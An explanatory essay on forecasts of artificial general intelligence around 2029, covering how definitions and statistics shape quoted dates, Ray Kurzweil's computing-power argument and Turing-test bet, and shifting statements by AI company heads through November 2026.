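# Forecasts of artificial general intelligence around 2029, and how they have shifted

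## What a forecast of AGI in 2029 claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do the cognitive work humans can do. Forecasts of when it will arrive vary widely. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has said 2029 since 1999. Some heads of AI laboratories name years between 2028 and 2030. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, moved his forecast to 2028 or 2029 in October 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). On Metaculus, a platform that pools the public's predictions, the median estimate in June 2026 was 2028 for one AGI question and 2032 for a harder one. The median expert forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) was 2050.

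Part of this spread is real disagreement about how fast AI is improving, but a good deal of it comes from people answering different questions. A year alone doesn't specify what the machine must be able to do by then, or how likely the forecaster thinks that is. "2029" could mean a one-in-ten chance of a machine that passes for human in a long chat, or an even chance of one that can replace every office worker.

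### How high the bar is

No definition of AGI is universally accepted. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the popular claim that current systems are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It tests the claim against the main families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim passed if AGI means performance on tasks, but failed if it means a full human-like profile of abilities or skill at learning new things. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement, but it shows that the same systems can count as AGI under one definition and not under another.

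The bars that forecasters use can still be put in a rough order of difficulty.

The lowest is a long Turing test. In 1950 Alan Turing suggested replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge converses with a hidden machine and tries to tell it from a person. In the long version, the judges have a couple of hours and are told to ask awkward questions, but a machine could still pass without ever completing a week's work. *AGI When?*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, counts a pass as the arrival of AGI and cites a bet between Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor as a source of possible rules.

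Then there are fixed lists of tests. Metaculus opened its easier question in 2020 as *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. A single system had to:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, from a contest for chatbots;
- score 90% on the Winograd puzzles, which turn on working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, from pictures of the exam pages;
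- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of under 100 hours of play.

A typical college graduate can do all this, and whoever wrote the question admitted that it set an "arguably somewhat lower bar" than a neighbouring one. The harder Metaculus question, which Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces, requires a two-hour adversarial Turing test, the assembly of a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from written instructions, and an average of 90% on a broad set of exam questions. Since the long Turing test is one of these requirements, no system can meet them all before passing it. The easier question requires only a milder Turing test, so a system could meet its requirements before or after passing the long one.

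*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that the harder of these lists is both too strict, because it requires robotics, and too lax, because a system could satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

A more demanding approach compares an AI with a person across all of cognition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) requires an AI's cognitive skills to be at least as broad and deep as those of a well-educated adult. The paper divides cognition using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistical work on test results, and applies the kinds of tests that psychologists give people. The systems of 2025 were strong in areas that rely on book knowledge but very weak in others, such as storing long-term memories.

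Hassabis sets a much higher human standard for AGI, one that most well-educated adults would fail. At Davos in January 2026, he asked for every cognitive capability humans have, up to Einstein's and Picasso's, and then added the physical skill of elite athletes (transcript reprinted in Marcus, 2026, *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*). *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to any human standard, arguing that human cognition is not very general and that talk of "cognitive tasks" excludes physical ones like walking.

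Economic definitions of AGI are based on the work a system can do. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but it is vague about both "most" and "outperform". The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is much more exact. It requires a commercially available system to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. This is considerably harder to meet than OpenAI's standard because it covers every such occupation and compares the system with 90th-percentile professionals.

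The most demanding definition is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term from the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers. HLMI is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, including physical tasks such as plumbing. The surveys include a separate question about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point when machines could fully take over every occupation.

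(A few definitions do not fit on this ladder. The AI researcher François Chollet's, one of those collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), is about how efficiently a system acquires new skills. That is a rate of learning, and it does not translate neatly into any amount of work done.)

One person with a single view of how AI is progressing will therefore give different years for different milestones. In April 2025, Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave a middle date of 2030 for a "superhuman coder" and 2031 for AGI because he allowed a year to get from one to the other, according to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The Metaculus crowd puts its harder list about four years after its easier one.

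The most extreme case is the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which researchers gave 2047 for HLMI ("every task") and 2116 for FAOL ("every occupation"), according to Aguilera Briones. 80,000 Hours finds the 69-year gap hard to explain, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Some respondents may have assumed that people would still work in jobs such as the priesthood, and others may not have thought carefully about the question. Either way, the wording of a question can affect a forecast more than respondents' beliefs about computers do.

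People can also agree about the near future of AI and still disagree about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades off. A crucial difference is how much they infer from a high score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) about the progress still needed to reach AGI.

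### What the year stands for

Careful forecasters spread their probability estimates over many years. Suppose one such forecaster, Anna, is writing in October 2026 and uses one fixed threshold for AGI.

| By the end of | Anna's chance that AGI has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% |
| 2028 | 16% |
| 2029 | 25% |
| 2034 | 50% |
| 2050 | 75% |
| 2100 | 90% |

The missing 10% covers everything after 2100, including never.

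Anna's *median* date, the year by which she gives AGI an even chance of arriving, is 2034. Her 25% and 10% quantiles, the dates by which she gives it those chances, are 2029 and early 2028. Her *most likely year*, or mode, is the single year to which she assigns the most probability. Her probability that AGI has arrived rises by nine percentage points during 2029. Suppose she then gives seven points to 2030, six to 2031, and so on down to three in 2034. Her most likely year is then 2029, even though she gives AGI only a 25% chance of arriving by the end of that year.

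A newspaper could report Anna's forecast as "AGI by 2029, says forecaster", "AGI as early as 2028", "AGI expected in the 2030s", or "One in four chance of no AGI before 2051". Each headline accurately reports a number from her forecast, but a reader who saw any two of them would think that Anna had changed her mind or that they came from different forecasters.

Her numbers are lopsided because AGI cannot arrive in the past, which leaves little room on the early side, while delays have no natural limit. This *long right tail* pulls the average well past the median. If Anna averaged the arrival dates over only those futures where AGI comes before 2100, spreading her later probability evenly, she would get about 2041. Real forecasts have the same shape. When the Metaculus median for the easier list was June 2028, the middle half of the forecast ran from November 2026 to March 2032, roughly a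 year and a half before the median to nearly four years after it.

Headlines can misrepresent real forecasts in this way too. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* reported an analysis of surveys in which the 50% point fell between 2040 and 2061. The 2026 date came from one person, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The article also said that a 2023 survey of 2,778 scientists suggested AGI "by 2040 at the latest". This seems to be the AI Impacts survey, but its median was 2047, and a median isn't a latest date, since half of the probability lies beyond it.

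Confusing the mode with the median can make a forecaster appear to have changed their mind. When the AI Futures Project published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, considered 2027 the most likely year, but his median was already 2028. The group released a new model some months later, and several newspapers, including The Guardian, reported a delay after comparing the old most likely year with the new model's central estimate. The AI Futures Project objected that this was the wrong comparison, although Kokotajlo's own median had also moved later, from 2028 to the end of 2030.

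Other forecasts are *conditional*, meaning that they hold only if something else is true. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 is an example. Its expert panel first estimated the chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the median answer was 80%. Assuming that this happens, the experts then gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Removing the condition means multiplying these chances by 0.8, which lowers the 50% by 2050 to 40% and moves the even chance to about 2057. This is only rough, since multiplying one group median by another need not give the median of what individuals believe. Still, the panel as a whole seems to expect AGI several years later than an "expert median of 2050" suggests. For Anna, who puts only 10% beyond 2100, the same condition would shift the median by just one year.

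Someone who says "2029" in an interview and stops there has not told us which of these numbers it is.

### Why a published date moves

The simplest reason for a shift is that the forecaster learned something. In July 2022 Lifland moved his median from about 2060 to about 2050 because he had badly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. In November 2025 Kokotajlo moved his forecast to a later date, when events were running somewhat behind his scenario. Forecasters also learn by finding mistakes. Lifland moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025 partly because of corrections to his group's model.

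A year that passes without AGI is evidence about when it will arrive, even if nothing else happens. Suppose 2029 ends without AGI and Anna has learned nothing else. She removes the 25% she had placed on the years up to then and scales up the rest to total 100%, which moves her median from 2034 to about 2042. She has not become more sceptical about AI, and her old forecast was not exactly wrong, since things with a 25% chance usually don't happen.

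A forecast date can also change because the criteria behind it changed. The Metaculus question that includes the SAT and *Montezuma's Revenge* was originally about "Artificial General Intelligence", but the platform later retitled it *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). Anyone who tracks "the Metaculus AGI date" by its label without noticing the change will combine forecasts for two different lists of criteria.

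Changes in the definition of AGI are harder to spot in one person's forecasts. At Davos, Hassabis gave five to ten years, using a definition that included the physical abilities of athletes. A few months later he said 2030, give or take a year, and by October he said two to three years. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes the October definition as the full range of human *cognitive* abilities and doesn't mention physical ones. His forecast may have shortened only because recent progress impressed him, and he says that he keeps "updating nearer and nearer". But if he has dropped the physical abilities, the new definition accounts for some of the change in his forecast.

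Finally, different people may be answering. Suppose five forecasters have medians of 2029, 2031, 2035, 2045 and 2060. The group's median is 2035. If two newcomers join with 2028 and 2030, it falls to 2031, though nobody has changed their mind. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks named individuals for this reason. In its chart, most of them moved their dates later during 2025, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved theirs earlier. But the people on the chart used different definitions, some used several, and the chart's maker had to guess at many of the ranges.

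The Forecasting Research Institute compares only the people who answered twice, so turnover cannot explain any change it finds. It asked 264 experts and superforecasters (people picked for their record on short-range questions) how much AI would matter by 2040, then asked them again nine months later. On a ten-point scale of technological importance, the experts moved up by 0.20 and the superforecasters by 0.39.

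Forecasts often differ for several reasons at once. In 2022, a group of 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, under the harder Metaculus definition. In 2023, Samotsvety, another team with a strong forecasting record, used the same definition and gave about 28% by 2030. Samotsvety had new evidence, because ChatGPT had come out in between. But as 80,000 Hours points out, its members had also spent far more time on AI and were probably more inclined to think it important to begin with. We can't tell from the two figures alone how much of the 18-year difference is due to the new evidence and how much to the difference in forecasters.

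## Ray Kurzweil's extrapolation from computing power

Ray Kurzweil has forecast artificial general intelligence for 2029 since 1999. He is an inventor in text recognition, speech recognition and music synthesis, and now works as a researcher at Google. He set out the case for 2029 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and, at greater length, in *The Singularity is Near* (2005). In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he wrote that events had kept to his schedule.

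Kurzweil reached the 2029 date by extending a trend in the price of computing until a cheap machine matched the human brain's computing power, then allowing some years for the software. The Singularity in his titles is a later event, his name for the point around 2045 when he expects people to merge with AI and multiply their intelligence. The two are easy to mix up. The engineer Dan Luu, who has reviewed the records of several well-known futurists, cites an article that does so in its headline, "A Google Exec Just Claimed The Singularity Will Happen by 2029".

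### How the price of computing gives a date

Kurzweil starts from what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, so the computing power that a dollar buys grows exponentially. Any one technology eventually reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did in the 1950s when engineers could no longer shrink them. Kurzweil argues that this creates pressure to find a successor (in that case the transistor), so the overall exponential growth continues. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, traces the curve back to the 1890 US census, the first to use automatic machines, and says that neither world wars nor recessions have disturbed it. He also thinks the growth is *doubly* exponential, meaning that the doublings come faster and faster.

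He then estimates the brain's speed. The 1999 book uses 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations per second, treating each connection between neurons as a small calculator. In Edge's *The Singularity* he counts about a hundred trillion connections, all working at once, so the 1999 total implies around 200 calculations per second for each. The 2005 book uses a similar figure. According to the page-by-page reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, it puts all living human brains together at about 10²⁶ calculations per second, which is roughly 10¹⁶ for each of several billion people.

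The two curves cross when $1,000 buys as many calculations per second as the brain performs. Kurzweil expected this around 2020. The calculation is:

crossing year = starting year + doubling time × log₂(brain's speed ÷ speed that $1,000 buys in the starting year)

Suppose that $1,000 bought a billion calculations per second in 1999 (a round number), and that this speed doubles every year. The brain is 20 million times faster. Twenty-four doublings multiply the starting speed by about 17 million, so $1,000 of computing would match the brain's speed after slightly more than 24 years, in 2023. Matching it by 2020 would require a doubling about every ten months on average, so it matters whether the growth is doubly exponential.

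Computing power per dollar has grown more slowly since 2005 than Kurzweil predicted. In a timeline from the mid-2000s, printed in the trade paper Computerwoche, he predicted that $1,000 would buy the equivalent of one brain in 2020 and a thousand brains in 2030, or one doubling a year. His 2024 book reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, adjusted for inflation. That is 13.5 doublings in roughly 18 years, or one every 16 months.

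Here is the same example with both doubling times, and with the brain estimate a hundred times lower and higher.

| Brain's calculations per second | Crossing year if computing doubles every 12 months | Crossing year if it doubles every 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10¹⁴ | 2016 | 2022 |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2023 | 2031 |
| 2 × 10¹⁸ | 2029 | 2040 |

If Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is off by a factor of a hundred, the date when computers match it moves by nearly seven years at the faster rate of growth and about nine at the slower one. This is surprisingly little, and I think it explains much of the argument's appeal, because with exponential growth even a very rough estimate of the target gives a fairly precise date. But Kurzweil expects computers to match the brain's power in 2020 and AI to reach human level in 2029, only nine years later. If the brain is a hundred times faster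 than he thought, it could take all nine of those years just to build fast enough hardware.

The hardware arrived later than Kurzweil forecast. In 2020, $1,000 still did not buy the computing power he attributed to a human brain. A late-2010s iMac Pro costing over $10,000 performed about 11 trillion calculations per second, less than a thousandth of his estimate for the brain. Graphics cards offered more computing power per dollar, so this comparison overstates how far hardware lagged behind his forecast.

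Luu objects that Kurzweil looks at the shape of a curve and ignores what produces it. When Kurzweil was predicting doubly exponential growth, chip engineers already expected that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed. Luu remembers this being well known enough to come up in undergraduate classes. He also thinks growth seemed to accelerate partly because the curve was fitted through one very old data point, from before silicon chips. The 11,200-fold gain is evidence against the view that exponential growth would stop, but it doesn't support the claim that the doublings would keep getting faster.

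### The years for software

Kurzweil agrees that a computer as fast as a brain is no use without software to run on it. In the Edge conversation he said that many observers accepted his hardware forecast and that the software was the controversial part. In his 2005 book he called the software "even more critical" than the hardware.

Kurzweil's plan was to reverse-engineer the brain. In AI Impacts' reconstruction of his argument, the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, and so was the size of the databases built from scans. Researchers were quick to turn such data into working models, so he expected understanding of the brain to grow exponentially too. According to the timeline in Computerwoche, computers would be able to simulate an entire human brain by 2025 and match human intelligence by 2030.

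AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil never converts this progress into years. He has a starting point, a rate and a target for hardware, but only a rate for software. If nobody knows what scanning resolution is needed, or whether scans are enough, resolution could double every year and still be decades away from what is needed. The nine years between 2020 and 2029 are therefore much closer to a guess than the crossing date is.

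Kurzweil's own figures can be used to check how much the hardware matters. He had predicted that by 2009 a top supercomputer would perform 20 million billion calculations per second, his estimate for the brain. IBM's Sequoia reached that speed in 2012. Anyone with access to a machine like that had as much computing power as he thought a brain had, but human-level AI did not follow within a few years. A defender of Kurzweil could answer that cheap computing matters more than a single expensive machine, because it lets thousands of people experiment. They could also say that training an AI takes far more computation than running it, which is why later forecasting models estimate the computation needed for training instead. Both answers seem right to me, but accepting the second means giving up the comparison between a $1,000 computer and a brain.

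Another objection is that little in the forecast could be checked before 2029. Kurzweil replied in 2010 that his most important predictions were the ones implicit in his exponential graphs, and that these had stayed on course. But the graphs mostly measure hardware, so they could stay on course for decades without showing whether the software would arrive. His prediction of a whole-brain simulation in 2025 did provide an interim test of the software plan. If he meant a working model of a particular person's brain, nobody had one by the end of that year.

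Large language models arrived instead. They learn statistical patterns from text and then improve through feedback, and engineers did not need a map of the brain to build them. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil counts GPT-4 and Google's Gemini among the signs of progress. They may be good evidence for AGI by 2029, but they are awkward support for his original reasoning, because his estimate of how many years the software would take was not based on this approach. The most defensible version of his argument is probably the loosest one, that if computing becomes cheap enough, somebody will find a way to turn it into intelligence. That version fits what happened quite well, but it doesn't determine whether AGI will arrive in 2029 or 2045.

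### The bet with Mitch Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil and Kapor made the first of the Long Now Foundation's long-term public bets. Kapor bet that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil bet that one would (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

Turing left most details of his test open, so the two men had to agree on their own. The rules in Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, work like this:

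1. A committee of three, with one member for each side and one in the middle, chooses three judges. It also chooses three people, unknown to the judges, to compete against the computer.
2. Each judge interviews all four contestants by text message for two hours each. This makes 24 hours of interviews in total.
3. Each judge decides whether each contestant is human or a machine, and ranks the four from least human to most human.
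4. To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Its median rank must also equal or beat the median ranks of at least two of the three people.

The ranking makes the test much harder. A machine would fail if two judges decided it was probably human but still found all three real people more convincing.

Contestants can lie about their lives, so the computer may invent a childhood. The rules define a human as someone whose intelligence isn't enhanced by any machine, even an external computer. This seems to bar judges from using an AI to help them identify the computer. A full session has at least three trials, though the general rules don't say how to combine their results. Committee members can call a session early if they find funding, and the rules provide for a final session in 2029.

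A machine has already passed a shorter Turing test. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. In each game, a questioner held two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with an AI, and then had to say which was the person. Some of the AIs had instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Others had little more than an instruction to seem human. The experiment also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the questioners could recognize a weak imitation of a person.

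| System | How often questioners chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing the character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, playing the character | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without the character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without the character | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without the character | 21% |

Questioners guessing at random would pick the model over the real person 50% of the time. They picked GPT-4.5 much more often than that in both groups of participants. LLaMa's results were less consistent, at 45% among the undergraduates and 65% on Prolific.

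This is a real pass of a three-party Turing test, but it doesn't settle the bet, which requires a session under its own rules with interviews 24 times as long. Half of the games that Jones and Bergen analysed had eight messages or fewer. It is much easier to keep up an invented character for eight messages than for two hours, when a judge can return to an earlier answer or teach the machine a new game.

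The questioners also weren't trying very hard. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they said something strange to see how the other side would react, or tried to override the AI's instructions, but few tried either. Judges picked by a committee with a Kapor supporter on it would presumably know these tricks. Even so, forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave an 85% chance in September 2025 that a machine would pass under the bet's rules in time.

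### What he has changed and what he hasn't

On 22 June 2024, Kurzweil emailed Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims that AGI is near, to say that he had "not revised and not redefined" his forecast. Marcus had interpreted Kurzweil's interview with the journalist Steven Levy as moving the date to a later year, perhaps 2032. Kurzweil still expected that by 2029 AI would be able to do any cognitive task an educated human can. His comment to Levy was about AI matching the best human poets, which he considers a higher bar than AGI and one that might take longer. Marcus (2024) published the correction and praised Kurzweil for sticking to his position, but stood by his own prediction that AGI won't arrive by 2029.

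So the move to 2032 never happened. At the HumanX conference in April 2026 Kurzweil again gave 2029, this time as the latest date.

Kurzweil's date of 2029 has changed less than his description of what will arrive then. The bet's rules treat passing the Turing test as a demonstration of human-level intelligence, and the 2005 book does much the same. In the 2024 email, the standard is the ability to do every cognitive task an educated person can do. Kurzweil sees no redefinition, and he is consistent if he believes that a long enough conversation would expose any important gap in a machine's abilities. If he is wrong about that, a machine could pass the test by 2029 without being AGI.

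Kurzweil has also been flexible about what counts as being right. In a film he made about the Singularity, an AI called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. He accepted in 2010 that Kapor would win their bet if this happened, but argued that his view of the future would still be "essentially correct", because Kapor's side thinks he is wrong by centuries, if a machine ever passes at all. This is a reasonable reply to Kapor, but it is less helpful to someone planning around the date. Kurzweil has said 2029 "at the latest" in one statement and allowed a margin of at least four years in another, without giving a probability for either.

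Kurzweil also forecasts levels of AI beyond AGI. According to the publisher's description of his 2024 book, AI will pass human intelligence by the end of this decade, become superintelligent during the 2030s, and enhance human intelligence a millionfold by 2045 through direct connections to the brain. The evidence for the later forecasts is weaker. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, the computing power produced worldwide each year equals that of all living human brains by the early 2030s, but Kurzweil doesn't place the Singularity until yearly production is a billion times greater. AI Impacts doesn't see why the early-2030s level wouldn't be disruptive enough. The schedule also requires the computing power that $1,000 buys to rise from 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s to 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s. It would have to double every six months or less, compared with every 16 months since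 2005, the rate his latest book implies.

### His record on other predictions

Kurzweil's best-known evidence for his method is his record of past predictions. In 2010 he graded 147 predictions that *The Age of Spiritual Machines* had made for 2009. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up the 86% that his admirers often quote. In an earlier count, which appears in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he counted 108 predictions in the same book and put 102 of them, or 94%, in the top two groups.

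Kurzweil grades his own predictions generously. The book said that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he marked this correct partly because people carried iPods and phones in their pockets. It also said that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He called this essentially correct after counting the processors in the printer, headset and other devices on and around a person's desk.

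Other people have graded the same book less favourably. Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to mark them on a five-point scale from true to false. They found 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and couldn't decide about the rest. According to the accompanying notes on method, each volunteer received the statements in a different random order, so anyone who stopped early would still have marked a fair sample. A second group, which another organiser recruited separately, marked 30% true and 57% false. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil is an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself.

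The predictions for 2019 did worse. In a follow-up, 34 volunteers marked 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that they rated 24% true or weakly true and 67% false or weakly false. Some of the clearest failures involved virtual reality. Kurzweil had expected phone calls with three-dimensional images good enough to make people think the caller was in the room.

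Luu arrived at only 7%, using a list of predictions on Wikipedia that an article repeating the 86% claim had linked to.

These percentages are rough, partly because they depend on how a grader divides the text into predictions. One passage in the book said that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's grading counted this as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the ambitious half false and the obvious half true, for a score of 50%. Predictions about faster laptops and faster supercomputers also tend to succeed or fail together, so a long list of them provides less evidence than its length suggests. There is also no good baseline for comparison. Armstrong thought that even 30% was far better than chance for claims this specific, but nobody asked a group of ordinary engineers in 1999 to write down their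 own predictions.

Kurzweil says critics pick out his failures and ignore everything he got right. That is a good answer to an article listing five mistakes, but the volunteers marked every statement they were given. He argues more convincingly that his predictions were for decades, not single years, so one that comes true in 2011 shouldn't count as a failure for 2009. By his account, translation apps for phones became popular only in the last weeks of 2009, so a strict marker checking that summer would have failed a prediction that was about to come true.

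His forecast for life expectancy is a more worrying precedent. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year. Luu notes that by 2016 he was predicting this for 2029. He had also assumed that life expectancy was already rising by almost half a year per year, when the true figure was about 0.3 worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. To his credit, he has never pushed back his AGI date like this, but a forecaster faces little pressure to push back a thirty-year prediction until near the end.

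If Kurzweil tends to be right about what will happen but wrong about when, the corrected date for AGI depends on the kind of timing error he makes. Suppose the predictions he made in 1999 for 2009 actually described 2019. He might always be ten years early, which would move AGI from 2029 to 2039. Or everything might take twice as long as he expects, in which case the thirty years from 1999 to 2029 become sixty and AGI arrives in 2059.

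## Statements by company heads and leading scientists

Kurzweil has kept the same forecast, 2029, since 1999. Heads of AI companies revise their forecasts much more often and seldom say how likely they think their dates are. Some of the best-known statements are listed below, with the level of AI each speaker meant and, where there is one, an earlier statement for comparison.

| Speaker | When | AGI date (chance, if given) | Bar | Earlier statement |
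|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | 2028 or 2029 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | January 2026: 2031 to 2036 |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | December 2025 | 2028 (50%) | "Minimal AGI", able to do the cognitive tasks that people typically can | 2011: about 2028 |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | October 2024: perhaps as early as 2026 |
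| Elon Musk, xAI | January 2026 | 2026 or 2027 | Smarter than any one human | March 2024: 2025 |
| Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google | April 2025 | 2028 to 2030 | As smart as the best mathematicians, physicists and artists | – |
| Masayoshi Son, SoftBank | October 2023 | By 2033 | Ten times as intelligent as all humans together | – |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | 2026 | Already here | In 2024, doing well on any test people take | March 2024: by 2029 |
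| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Late 2025 | Already passed, more or less | None; he calls AGI "underdefined" | – |
| Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI | October 2025 | About 2035 | Any economically valuable task, at human level | – |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | May 2026 | Not before 2030 | Every human ability, including physical ones | June 2024: not by 2029 |
| Ege Erdil, Mechanize | November 2026 | 2040 (50%) | Full automation of work | Several decades away |

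Legg and Hassabis co-founded the same laboratory and presumably see the same unreleased models. Their dates in the table are almost identical, but Hassabis is now the more optimistic of the two because his definition of AGI is more demanding. Legg defines it by what an ordinary person can do, and he expects a system that matches the best human minds to come some years later. Hassabis's definition is closer to that later system.

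In an exchange at Davos that Marcus reprints, the interviewer recalled Altman saying he wished everyone could agree that we had "whooshed by" AGI and were moving on to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Hassabis replied that AGI shouldn't become a marketing term.

Yann LeCun, who formerly led AI research at Meta, isn't in the table because his main disagreement is about method. He doesn't think large language models can reach human-level intelligence, however large they are. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes how Karpathy reversed his view of how well AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) worked between October and December 2025. That change isn't a new forecast of when AGI will arrive.

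### How three forecasts moved

In mid-2025, Demis Hassabis gave perhaps a 50% chance of AGI within five to ten years, according to Yeniçağ's *Nobel ödüllü Google Deepmind CEO'su Demis Hassabis'ten kritik yapay genel zeka öngörüsü*. He said the 20-year plan with which he started DeepMind in 2010 was almost exactly on schedule. That August he repeated the five-to-ten-year range but added "possibly the lower end", according to PC Gamer's *DeepMind CEO makes big brain claims*.

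In both interviews, in August 2025 and October 2026, he defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities humans have, so comparing them avoids most of the problem with the broader definition he used at Davos. Over those 14 months, his forecast moved from roughly 2030–2035 to 2028–2029. This looks like a real change of mind, mostly about the latest date, which moved about six years earlier, while the earliest moved about two.

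In its profile of 21 October, The Wall Street Journal compared his new estimate of two to three years with his estimate of three to five years from earlier in 2026. The drop is much larger when measured from the five to ten years he gave at Davos.

Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis attributes some of his confidence to progress with agents. But in April 2026 he still said AI lacked basic abilities, such as learning continuously from experience, keeping track of information over long tasks and reasoning consistently. If these problems remain, his forecast depends on somebody solving them within three years. He has not clearly lowered his standard for AGI either. His proposed test, which very few humans would pass, is to train a system only on what people knew before one of Einstein's discoveries and see whether it can make the discovery itself. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades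 humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) describes a cutoff of 1901 and the discoveries of 1905, while Free Press Journal gives a cutoff of 1911 and general relativity.

Anthropic's forecast changed mainly in its wording, from an early possibility to an expectation. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, the company's head, Dario Amodei, wrote that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026, though it might also take much longer. Five months later, Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations on AI policy. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the relevant passage, in which the company cites Amodei's essay and says it expects such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. Between the essay and the recommendations, Amodei gave a timeline of two to three years at Davos, so his own view may have firmed up as well.

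Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, was sceptical of Anthropic's forecast but noted that no other AI company seemed to have an official one. Anthropic deserves some credit for giving a date and a fairly clear standard, Nobel-level ability across most disciplines, including biology and engineering. AI has since made great progress in mathematics, and OpenAI claims to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous problems with a million-dollar prize. But in late November 2026, with the date almost due, no public system clearly meets Anthropic's standard.

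Huang's statements are less dramatic than they sound. In March 2024 he said that AGI would arrive within five years if it means doing well on every test people take. Two years later he said AGI had already arrived. AI systems had improved enormously on exams in between, so he could reasonably claim that his forecast had come true early, but he was not close to right by Hassabis's or Marcus's standards.

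### The revisions of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Four researchers had spent 11 weeks inside the company. They estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as in previous years on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI was helping with the work. Within three weeks several well-known forecasters had made their predicted dates much earlier, and some said they had been wrong.

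In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo said things were going "somewhat slower" than his *AI 2027* scenario and moved his forecast to around 2030, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. He has since written that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". His colleague Eli Lifland moved his median forecast for when an AI will be able to take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027.

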